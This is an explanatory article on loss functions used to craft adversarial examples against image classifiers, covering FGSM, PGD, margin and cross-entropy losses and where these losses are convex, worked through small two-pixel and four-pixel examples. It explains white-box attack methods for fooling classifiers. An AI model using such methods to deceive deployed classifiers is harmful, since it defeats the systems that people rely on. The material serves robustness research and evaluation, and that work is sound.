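# Loss functions for crafting adversarial examples, and where they are convex

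## What the attacker optimises

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a person sees the same animal or road sign in a photograph as before, but an image classifier puts it in another category, often with high confidence. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to the spam filters of 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradient methods to find such inputs for neural networks. One of the groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

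Most attacks leave a trained network's weights unchanged and adjust its input. A loss function turns the network's output into a single number that grows as the output moves away from the true label. The gradient of that number is a list of its slopes, one per pixel, and gives the direction in which to change each pixel. How well the attack works depends a good deal on whether the loss has usable slopes and whether it is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped.

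### A classifier with two pixels

A classifier with weights θ takes an input x and outputs one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, the softmax probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Take a picture with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and three classes: cat, dog and fox. Let the logits be

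z_cat = 4x₁ − x₂

z_dog = −x₁ + 4x₂

z_fox = 3.5 − 3.5x₁ − 3.5x₂

The fixed numbers in these lines are θ. A real network has far more of them and passes the input through several non-linear layers first, but a single linear layer is enough to show the mechanics. At x = (0.6, 0.4) the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the probabilities are about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The true label, y, is cat, so the classifier labels this picture correctly.

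### Smallest change or fixed budget

Write δ for the change that the attacker adds to x. One way to state the attack is to ask for the smallest δ that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the classifier mislabels x + δ, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form, with one chosen wrong label, and Carlini and Wagner kept it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and L0 counts the pixels that differ. None of these matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. In the example, the score for dog exceeds the score for cat once x₂ exceeds x₁, and the nearest point on that boundary is (0.5, 0.5). The smallest change is therefore 0.1 in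 L∞ and about 0.14 in L2. In L0 it is one pixel, since darkening x₁ to just below 0.4 is enough.

The other way is to fix a perturbation budget ε in advance and look for the highest loss L within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) and most work on defences use the budget version, where the attacker looks for an adversarial example within a fixed limit on the size of the change. This problem is closely linked to finding the smallest change, because an adversarial example exists within the budget only if the smallest change that causes an error fits inside it. A smallest-change attack yields a distance for each input, while a budget attack either succeeds or fails on each one. The share of test inputs that the classifier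 still gets right under a budget attack is its robust accuracy, which is lower when the attack is stronger.

The attack so far has been untargeted, because any wrong label would do. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is usually harder to achieve. To turn the cat into a fox, the attacker must darken both pixels by slightly more than 0.2, twice the change needed for dog. With a budget of 0.15, an untargeted attack on this picture can succeed, but a targeted attack towards fox cannot. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker can always get an untargeted result by running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original picture, though this takes more computation.

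All of this assumes white-box access, which NIST defines broadly as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. The architecture and weights are enough to compute a gradient. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, and must either estimate gradients from many queries or attack a substitute network and hope the result also works on the target. Real attackers may not use gradients. NIST cites a case study of a commercial phishing detector whose opponents cropped, masked or blurred their images. The main reason for studying white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

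### Why the attacker needs a surrogate

An untargeted attacker wants to raise the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The table follows the two-pixel picture along the straight line from (0.6, 0.4) across the boundary. Its last two columns give the margin loss and the cross-entropy, which have usable slopes.

| Input x | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Predicted label | 0-1 loss | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
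|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) | (2.00, 1.00, 0) | cat | 0 | −1.0 | 0.41 |
| (0.55, 0.45) | (1.75, 1.25, 0) | cat | 0 | −0.5 | 0.58 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (1.55, 1.45, 0) | cat | 0 | −0.1 | 0.75 |
| (0.49, 0.51) | (1.45, 1.55, 0) | dog | 1 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| (0.45, 0.55) | (1.25, 1.75, 0) | dog | 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 |

The 0-1 loss is zero for the first three rows, although the picture gets steadily closer to the boundary. Its slope there is also zero, so a gradient search starting from the original picture has no direction to follow. At the boundary the loss jumps and has no slope, and beyond it the slope is zero again. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives this discontinuity as the reason researchers use a surrogate loss, a function with usable gradients that the attacker optimises instead of the 0-1 loss.

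The first choice of surrogate was the loss on which the network had been trained. It was already in the code and was differentiable by design, since training needs gradients too. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label:

CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

For the original picture this is −log 0.67, or 0.41. The margin loss skips the softmax and compares logits directly:

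margin(x, y) = max over i ≠ y of z_i, minus z_y

Here the margin loss is 1 − 2 = −1. If ties count as correct, the margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy, however, rises smoothly through the decision boundary. In this example the crossing happens at 0.80, and the attacker could not recognise it from that value alone.

### One gradient for the input, another for the weights

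Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to the input gives a formula that Croce and Hein write out:

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i ≠ y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

Moving along this gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises the other classes' logits, each in proportion to that class's current probability. For the two-pixel picture, the slopes of the logits are (4, −1) for cat, (−1, 4) for dog and (−3.5, −3.5) for fox. Weighted by −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, they add up to about (−1.90, 1.00), so the attacker can raise the loss by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second.

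Training uses the same loss and backpropagation, but differentiates with respect to θ and holds x fixed. The slope for the weight that links x₁ to cat, currently 4, is −0.33 × 0.6, or about −0.20. A training step moves against the gradient, so it increases this weight slightly and makes the classifier more confident in the label cat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combine attack and training in a single formula, with the attacker's maximisation over δ nested inside the defender's minimisation over θ.

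### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the input gradient into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. It appears when the attacker maximises a linear approximation of the loss near x, L(x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε independently of the others. The attacker therefore maximises the approximation by moving each pixel the full ε in the direction of its slope, however small that slope is. The predicted increase in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

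With ε = 0.15, the step moves the picture from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55), the last row of the table, and the label changes to dog. The approximation gives a gain of 0.15 × 2.90 = 0.43 in cross-entropy, but the true gain is 0.67 because the curve bends upwards, away from its tangent.

The example needs a budget as large as 0.15 only because it has so few pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift the score by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows with n. With ε = 0.007, they changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25. A simple softmax classifier then misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper network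 misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the method exactly maximises the loss within the L∞ budget. For a deep network, it relies on the loss gradient at x, which may differ from the gradient at a distance of ε.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and measure the slopes again after each one. That is projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps its name even though the attacker is climbing. Mądry and colleagues use this update for L∞ budgets:

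x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_old, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in it. For an L∞ budget, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and then to the range from 0 to 1. For an L2 budget, ignoring the pixel range, Π shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

On the example with ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1, the first step of PGD leads to (0.5, 0.5), exactly on the boundary. The new gradient is about (−3.00, 2.00), larger than before but with the same signs, so the second step leads to (0.4, 0.6). Both pixels have now moved by 0.2, which exceeds the budget, so the projection moves the point back to (0.45, 0.55). This is the same point that FGSM reached in one step. In a deep network the signs can change between steps, and then the two attacks end at different points. Many attackers also start from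 a random point inside the budget and repeat the run several times.

### Why convex problems are easy to minimise

Picture a marble in a smooth bowl. Wherever it starts, it rolls to the same lowest point. In an egg box it rolls into whichever hollow is nearest, and another hollow may be deeper. The bowl is the graph of a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points:

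f(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b) for all points a and b and every λ between 0 and 1

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a square is convex but a crescent is not. A local optimum is an allowed point that is at least as good as every allowed point near it, like the bottom of one hollow in an egg box. A global optimum is at least as good as every allowed point.

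Boyd and Vandenberghe state in *Convex Optimization* that every local minimum of a convex function f over a convex set is also global. El Ghaoui gives a proof in *Local and global optima in convex optimization*. Suppose a is a local minimum and b is any other point in the set. Moving a small fraction λ of the way from a towards b changes f by at most λ(f(b) − f(a)), by convexity. Since a is a local minimum, this change cannot be negative for small λ, so f(b) cannot be lower than f(a).

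When the problem is convex, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global one. Optimisation problems in general have no dependable solution method, but Boyd and Vandenberghe describe convex problems as solvable reliably and efficiently. Croce and Hein note that gradient steps of a fixed size may still fail to converge, even on a convex problem.

The attacker's allowed set is usually convex, which is one of the two conditions for a convex problem. L∞ and L2 budgets are convex sets, and so is the range of valid pixel values. An L0 budget, which limits the number of pixels changed, is not convex. If the limit is one pixel, for example, the average of two allowed changes to different pixels changes both and exceeds the limit.

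The budget attack is difficult because it maximises the cross-entropy. In the two-pixel example this loss is convex in x, but convexity guarantees that a local optimum is global only when minimising. With the budget widened to 0.3, the loss has a peak of 2.20 at the corner (0.3, 0.7), where the classifier outputs dog, and a lower peak of 1.41 at (0.3, 0.1), where it outputs fox. A PGD run with small steps that starts near the fox corner stays there, because every small allowed step away from that corner lowers the loss. This happens even with logits that are linear in x, and hidden layers can complicate the loss surface further.

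## Convex in the outputs, in the weights, or in the input

Whether cross-entropy is convex depends on which variable changes while everything else is held fixed. In a classifier, that variable can be the logits, the weights of the last layer, all the weights together, or the input.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Is cross-entropy convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Label | Yes |
| Weights of the last layer | Label, input and earlier layers | Yes |
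| All weights | Label and input | Not in general |
| Input | Label and all weights | Not in general, but yes inside an activation region of a ReLU network |

A ReLU is a hidden unit that outputs max(0, t), so it leaves a positive number t unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. An activation region is a set of inputs to the network for which the same ReLUs output a positive number.

Scardapane and Di Lorenzo (2017), in *Stochastic Training of Neural Networks via Successive Convex Approximations*, attribute the non-convexity of training to the network itself, since the loss functions used in practice are convex in the network's output. The same holds for attacks.

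### The logits

In the formula for cross-entropy, −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j), the first part is linear in the logits, so any curvature must come from the second, the log-sum-exp function. Its slope with respect to z_k is the softmax probability p_k. Let y_k be 1 if k is the true class and 0 otherwise. This list of zeros with a single one is the one-hot label. Then

∂CE/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

or p − y for all classes together. For the two-pixel picture this is about (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09), the weights that multiplied the slopes of the three logits in the previous section.

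Differentiating once more gives p_k(1 − p_k) when the same logit appears twice, and −p_j p_k for two different logits. The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian:

H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ contains every product p_j p_k. For the two-pixel picture, H is about:

| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.22 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
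| dog | −0.16 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| fox | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

H does not depend on the label. *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019) derives the same Hessian, −diag(p) + ppᵀ, for the log-probability of every class. Changing the true label therefore changes the gradient of the loss but not its curvature.

A function with second derivatives everywhere is convex exactly when its Hessian is positive semidefinite at every point, a test that Purdue University's *Convex functions* sets out. Positive semidefinite means that vᵀHv, the curvature along the direction v, is never negative, whatever v is. For cross-entropy,

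vᵀHv = Σ_k p_k v_k² − (Σ_k p_k v_k)²

This expression is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so it is the variance of v_k when class k is drawn at random with the softmax probabilities p_k, and a variance cannot be negative. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) uses this reading of H as a covariance matrix. El Ghaoui, in *Log-Sum-Exp (LSE) Function and Properties*, and He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, reach the same result through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Applied to the lists √p_k and √p_k·v_k, the inequality gives (Σ p_k v_k)² ≤ (Σ p_k)(Σ p_k v_k²), where Σ p_k = 1.

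The variance is zero only if all entries of v are equal. Moving the logits along such a v adds the same number to each of them, which changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Cross-entropy is therefore convex in the logits but flat in that direction, as He and colleagues point out.

The curvature also has an upper limit. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) shows that no eigenvalue of H exceeds the largest value of 2p_k(1 − p_k), which is at most 1/2. He et al. give a limit of 1/4, which is right for a classifier with a single logistic output but too low for softmax, where two equally likely classes give a curvature of exactly 1/2 along (1, −1)/√2.

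### Why the logarithm matters

Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, use another exact form of the loss:

CE = log(1 + exp(s)), where s = log Σ_{j ≠ y} exp(z_j) − z_y

The quantity s is a smoothed margin loss that replaces the maximum over rivals with log-sum-exp. For the two-pixel picture, s is −0.69, while the margin loss is −1. With only two classes, s is the rival's logit minus the true logit. If the rival's logit is fixed at 0 and the true logit is t, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−t)), which all the small examples below use.

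In the same two-class setting, softmax gives the true class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), an S-shaped curve. It bends upwards for negative t and downwards for positive t, so it is neither convex nor concave. Taking the logarithm removes the problem. For any number of classes,

log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The logarithm cancels the exponential in the numerator, leaving a linear term, and turns the denominator into a log-sum-exp that is subtracted from it. Log-sum-exp is convex, so the log-probability is concave, and its negative, the cross-entropy, is convex.

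Unlike cross-entropy, squared error has no logarithm to undo the exponential. The table compares the two losses at three values of t. The last row averages each loss's values at t = −8 and t = 0, which gives the height at t = −4 of the straight line between them.

| True logit t | p | Squared error (1 − p)² | Cross-entropy −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.999 | 8.000 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.964 | 4.018 |
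| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Average of −8 and 0 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 4.347 |

At t = −4 the squared error is 0.964, above the line at 0.625, so squared error is not convex in the logits. Cross-entropy stays below its line. Counting the error on both classes would double every squared error in the table and change nothing else.

Squared error is convex in the weights in linear regression, where no softmax comes between the model and the loss. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) derives its Hessian as 2XᵀX, where X is the table of training inputs, and this matrix is always positive semidefinite. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, explain the difference with the idea of a "matching loss". For a single neuron with any increasing, differentiable output function, they construct a loss that makes the training error convex in the weights.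 This matching loss is squared error for a neuron that outputs its raw score and cross-entropy for a logistic neuron.

### The weights of the last layer

The last layer computes the logits as z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the hidden layers. If the input and the earlier layers stay fixed, so does h, and the logits are linear in W and b. Let A be the matrix that turns a change v in these weights into a change Av in the logits. The curvature of the loss along v is

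vᵀAᵀHAv = (Av)ᵀH(Av) ≥ 0

because H is positive semidefinite. This is an instance of a general rule in eCampusOntario's *Convex Functions*: composition with an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant, preserves convexity. Adding up the losses of many training examples preserves it too. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) accordingly treats multiclass logistic regression, in which the last layer is the only layer, as a convex problem.

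The loss can also be convex in other weights. An example comes from He and colleagues, who study a single layer of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. The layer has three weight matrices, called query, key and value. If the query and key matrices are fixed, the logits in their set-up are linear in the value matrix, so the loss is convex in that matrix by the same argument.

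The choice of loss makes a large difference when training a single logistic neuron. Auer and colleagues prove that with squared error, n training examples and d weights can produce ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. They plot a case with ten examples and two weights that has 25 minima. Their simplest case has one weight w and two examples: input 10 with target 0.55, and input 0.7 with target 0.25. The total error is about 0.06 near w = 0, rises to 0.32 near w = −0.5, and falls again to 0.30 near w = −1.6. Gradient descent with small steps from w = −1 ends at the minimum near w = −1.6 instead of the much lower one near w = 0. With cross-entropy, the total loss on the same two examples is convex in w and has a single minimum.

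### All the weights

Training two layers together makes the loss non-convex in the weights. The smallest example has one input, fixed at 1, and one hidden unit with no ReLU. Its logit is the product of the two layers' weights, w₁w₂, so the loss is log(1 + exp(−w₁w₂)).

| (w₁, w₂) | Logit w₁w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.313 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.693 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.313 |

A convex function could not exceed 0.313 at the midpoint, but this loss is 0.693 there. The network computes a linear function of its input, so multiplying the weights is enough to make the loss non-convex in them jointly. The loss is still convex in w₁ alone and in w₂ alone. The surface has a saddle point at (0, 0), falling towards (1, 1) and rising towards (1, −1), where the loss is 1.313.

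Hidden units provide a more general argument, because their order is arbitrary. Take a network with two ReLUs and the logit

ReLU(a₁x) + ReLU(a₂x)

This logit equals |x| with weights (1, −1) and also with the weights swapped, (−1, 1). At the midpoint, (0, 0), both units output zero for every input. At x = 1, the losses are again 0.313 for both weight settings and 0.693 at the midpoint.

*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) describes this for networks of any depth. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten different units has 3,628,800 orderings, so each good setting of the weights has that many copies. A convex loss can have many equally good settings, but only if every point between two of them is at least as good. Averaging a network with a copy in which two units have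 swapped places makes those units identical, so the averaged network in effect has one unit fewer. If the task needs both units, the averaged network has a higher loss than the two copies, and the loss is therefore not convex in the weights.

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the pattern with a toy loss:

L(w₁, w₂) = log(½[(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²] + 1)

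Swapping the two weights does not change L, which is zero at (1, 2) and at (2, 1). At the midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), L is about 0.03. The lowest path between the two minima crosses a saddle point near (1.44, 1.44), where L is about 0.01.

### The input

If the two ReLU weights stay at 1 and −1 and x varies instead, the logit is |x| and the loss is log(1 + exp(−|x|)). The loss is 0.313 at x = 1 and x = −1 and 0.693 at x = 0, the same values as before, so it is not convex in the input either. An attacker who starts at x = 1 raises the loss by moving towards 0 and lowers it by moving away from it.

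The chain rule shows where such failures come from. Let J be the table of slopes of the logits with respect to the input, with one row per class. The input gradient is then Jᵀ(p − y), a compact form of the formula that Croce and Hein write out. A change in x alters p, because the logits change, and it may also alter J. Differentiating both gives the Hessian in the input:

∇²ₓCE = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²ₓz_k

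Yao, Gholami and colleagues apply this rule to the input in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018). Korbit and Zanon write it for the weights, with J and the second derivatives taken with respect to θ instead of x.

The term with J on both sides contains the curvature of the loss in the logits. It has the form AᵀHA from the last-layer argument, so it is positive semidefinite. Any negative curvature must come from the sum over classes, which contains the curvature of the network. The sum multiplies each logit's curvature by a coefficient, which is p_k − 1 (negative) for the true class and p_k (positive) for each rival. The loss can therefore fail to be convex where the true logit bends upwards or a rival's logit bends downwards. Designers can build networks that avoid both kinds of bend and are convex in the input.

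In a smooth variant of the |x| example, the two terms have opposing effects. If the true logit is x² and the rival's logit is 0, the loss is still 0.313 at x = ±1 and 0.693 at x = 0.

| x | Curvature from the loss | Curvature from the network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.54 | 0.25 |

At x = 0 the logit has zero slope, so the loss's curvature contributes nothing and the upward curve of x² produces a peak. At x = 1 the slope is 2, and the contribution from the loss's curvature outweighs the network's. Similarly, log(1 + exp(−w₁w₂)) has a saddle at (0, 0) because both slopes of the logit are zero there, leaving only the curvature of the product w₁w₂.

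Both terms shrink as the classifier becomes more confident in the true label. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) bounds the norm of diag(p) − ppᵀ by 2η when the true class has probability 1 − η, and the absolute values of the coefficients p_k − y_k add up to exactly 2η. The whole Hessian therefore goes to zero with η, provided that the derivatives of the logits stay bounded. The paper states this for the Hessian in the weights, but the same bounds apply to the Hessian in the input.

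### Inside an activation region

In a ReLU network, the curvature of the logits is zero almost everywhere. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes how to find the region around any input where the logits are affine. Fully connected layers, convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are affine everywhere, and so is batch normalisation once training is over. A ReLU is affine as long as it stays on or stays off, so each one adds a linear inequality on the network's input x that keeps the sign of the ReLU's own input the same. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several numbers, adds inequalities that keep the same number largest. Together these inequalities define the region, which is a polytope (a convex set with flat faces).

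On this polytope the logits are affine in x, so J is constant and every ∇²ₓz_k is zero. Only the positive semidefinite term of the Hessian remains, so the cross-entropy is convex there. In the |x| example, the regions are the two half-lines on either side of 0, and the loss is convex on each, although it has a peak where they meet.

Yao and colleagues prove that the input Hessian of a ReLU network is positive semidefinite almost everywhere, so they call the attacker's problem "saddle-free". They add that the loss is still not convex and attribute this to a discontinuity in the ReLU, but the ReLU is continuous and only its slope jumps. The second-derivative test for convexity requires a Hessian at every point, and the Hessian may not exist on the border between two linear regions. The description "saddle-free" also applies only away from these borders. For example, with the logit |x₁| − |x₂|,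 the loss has a saddle-shaped point at the origin, where four regions meet.

For an untargeted attack on the cross-entropy, convexity inside the region excludes isolated peaks there. Take a point x in the interior and a step u small enough for x + u and x − u to lie in the same region. By convexity,

L(x) ≤ ½[L(x + u) + L(x − u)]

At least one of the two steps therefore does not lower the loss. So a strict local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at every other point nearby, must lie on a border between regions or at the edge of the allowed set. In the two-pixel example the whole square is one region, so the two peaks in the previous section were at corners of the budget.

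Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive the curvature inside a region as Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. In the two-pixel classifier, the logits for cat, dog and fox change at rates of −5, 5 and 0 along (−1, 1), the direction FGSM followed. The curvature in that direction is the variance of these rates under the softmax probabilities, which is 18.3. Half of that times 0.15², the square of the step, is 0.21. Adding this to the rise in loss of 0.43 given by the tangent makes 0.64, close to the true rise of 0.67.

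The formula also limits how many independent input directions affect the loss. A picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Yao and colleagues note that the rank of the input Hessian is at most the number of classes, here ten. The flat direction in the logits lowers this bound to nine. Along the remaining directions, all logits change by the same amount, so the loss stays constant until the input leaves the region.

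Curvature has been of limited use to attackers so far. Yao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and with a version that first multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian. With ε = 0.02, FGSM reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 15.3%, but the second-order version reduced it only to 29.6%. They suspect that the Hessian's low rank caused numerical problems. Singla and colleagues give another reason to expect little benefit when a network is confident and has many classes. The Hessian then has approximately rank one, and its main direction is almost parallel to the gradient, so it adds little information about which way to change the input. They confirmed the effect on 1,000 ImageNet images while comparing methods for marking the pixels that matter most to a prediction. At low confidence, the results with and without the Hessian differed considerably.

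### Searching one region at a time

Within a fixed region, the search for the smallest change is convex, because any norm is convex and the condition that a given rival outscores the true class is a linear inequality. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) shows that the search for each rival is a quadratic program under the L2 norm and a linear program under L∞, both efficiently solvable. The attacker solves one such problem per rival and keeps the smallest change. In the two-pixel example, the nearest point where dog ties with cat is about 0.14 away in L2, and the nearest where fox ties with cat is about 0.25 away, so the attacker chooses dog.

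A similar method works for the margin loss with a fixed L∞ budget. Inside a region, each other class's logit minus the true class's logit is linear in x, so the attacker can maximise each difference exactly with a linear program and take the largest result. Cross-entropy does not split up this way, so the attacker still has to maximise a convex function.

Across the whole input space, however, the smallest-change problem is non-convex and NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Solving it in every region would give the exact answer, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Croce and colleagues check only a sample. They draw random points near the best adversarial example so far, solve the convex problems in the regions that contain those points, and move to any example they find with a smaller change. With 400 or 500 regions per run, they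 attacked networks of more than 2.5 million units. The robust accuracies they measured were similar to or significantly lower than those from PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The established attacks had overestimated robustness to L2 changes, sometimes by a large margin, for networks trained to resist L∞ attacks and for some with provable guarantees.

### The convexity that matters to an attacker

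The attacker controls only one of the four variables, the input, so the shape of the loss over x decides whether a gradient search can get stuck. Szegedy and colleagues' remark about what their attack would find if the loss were convex concerns convexity in the input. Convexity in the logits helps indirectly, because it makes one term of the input Hessian positive semidefinite, but it does not limit the curvature of the network.

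Non-convexity in the weights affects training, and is one reason two training runs can end with different classifiers. After training, θ is fixed, which leaves one loss surface over the input. Reordering the hidden units of the finished network may move θ a long way, to the other side of a ridge of high loss. But the network still computes the same function with the same input gradients, so PGD from the same starting point follows the same path.

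The curvature in the weights also does not determine the curvature in the input. Yao and colleagues give the example of a squared error ‖θx − y‖². Its Hessian in θ depends only on x, and its Hessian in x depends only on θ, so either can be large while the other is small.

Even the curvature in the input is a poor guide to robustness. Yao and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step). FGSM with ε = 0.02 cut accuracy to 12.9% for the network trained with batches of 512, and to 31.2% for the one trained with batches of 32. Yet on test images the first network had a smaller input gradient (10.4 against 23.6) and a smaller maximum curvature (100 against 235), which should have made it harder to attack.

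## Minimising towards a target, maximising away from the true label

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t and minimises the cross-entropy to that label, −log p_t. In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the cross-entropy to the true label, −log p_y. Both losses are convex in the logits, but convexity makes only the minimisation easier.

### One picture, two searches

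In the two-pixel classifier the logits are linear in the picture, so both losses are convex in x as well. Suppose the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.3 and wants the label fox. The loss to minimise is

−log p_fox = log(1 + exp(z_cat − z_fox) + exp(z_dog − z_fox))

where z_cat − z_fox = 7.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 3.5 and z_dog − z_fox = 2.5x₁ + 7.5x₂ − 3.5. Both differences shrink when either pixel gets darker, so PGD ends at the darkest allowed picture, (0.3, 0.1), wherever it starts. The loss there is 0.41, down from 2.41 for the original picture, and the label is fox. An untargeted attacker with the same budget faces the two peaks from the first section, so the result depends on the starting point.

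A convex function can have its minimum anywhere in the allowed set, but its maximum always occurs at an extreme point, which is an allowed point that does not lie between two others. Other points may tie with it. The extreme points of a square are its four corners, and those of a disc are its whole rim. The maximum occurs at an extreme point because, as inside an activation region, a point halfway between two others cannot have a higher loss than both. *NP/CLP Equivalence* (2015) traces the general result to a proof that Bauer published in 1960.

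This narrows the search, but rarely by enough. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down, so the L∞ budget around the image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, or about 10⁹²⁵. The gradient at one corner gives only a lower bound on the loss at the others, so it cannot rule out a higher loss elsewhere. Hazan (2019), in *Lecture Notes*, says optimisation is hard in general because algorithms improve their answers by local steps, and local information cannot confirm a global optimum. If the loss is convex, local information can confirm a global minimum but not a global maximum.

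### Two classes: an exact solution

With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(s)), where s is the rival's logit minus the true logit. For a linear classifier, s = w·x + b. The loss increases with s, so the attacker only has to maximise a linear function. *A Geometric Perspective on Polynomially Solvable Convex Maximization* (Han, Li and Li, 2026) describes the general rule that if a convex function depends on a single linear combination of the variables, it can be maximised by comparing the function's values at the two ends of the interval over which that combination ranges.

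A change δ moves s by w·δ. As in the derivation of FGSM, the best change under an L∞ budget moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

δ = ε · sign(w), which raises s by ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Let s = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.3. The four-pixel picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) then has s = −0.6, and the classifier labels it correctly. The table compares two changes to the picture, both within a budget of 0.1.

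| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Rise in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | |
| Change by sign | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.65 |
| Change in proportion to the weights | 0.1 | −0.033 | 0.017 | −0.067 | 0.475 |

The sign change brings s to 0.05, and the classifier makes a mistake. The proportional change leaves s at −0.125, because it uses the full budget on only one pixel. If a pixel reaches 0 or 1 before moving by ε, it stops there, and the solution is still exact because each pixel contributes to s separately.

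FGSM finds this best change in one step. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is w times the rival's softmax probability, which is positive, so the gradient has the same signs as w. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

The same formula gives the smallest budget that changes the label, |s|/‖w‖₁, which here is 0.6/6.5, or about 0.092. Under an L2 budget, the best change points along w, and the smallest budget is |s|/‖w‖₂, here about 0.16. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives both results.

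### Several classes: one linear problem per rival

The margin loss is the largest of the K − 1 differences z_i − z_y. An attacker who maximises it takes a maximum over changes and a maximum over rivals, and the order makes no difference:

max over δ of max over i ≠ y of (z_i − z_y) = max over i ≠ y of max over δ of (z_i − z_y)

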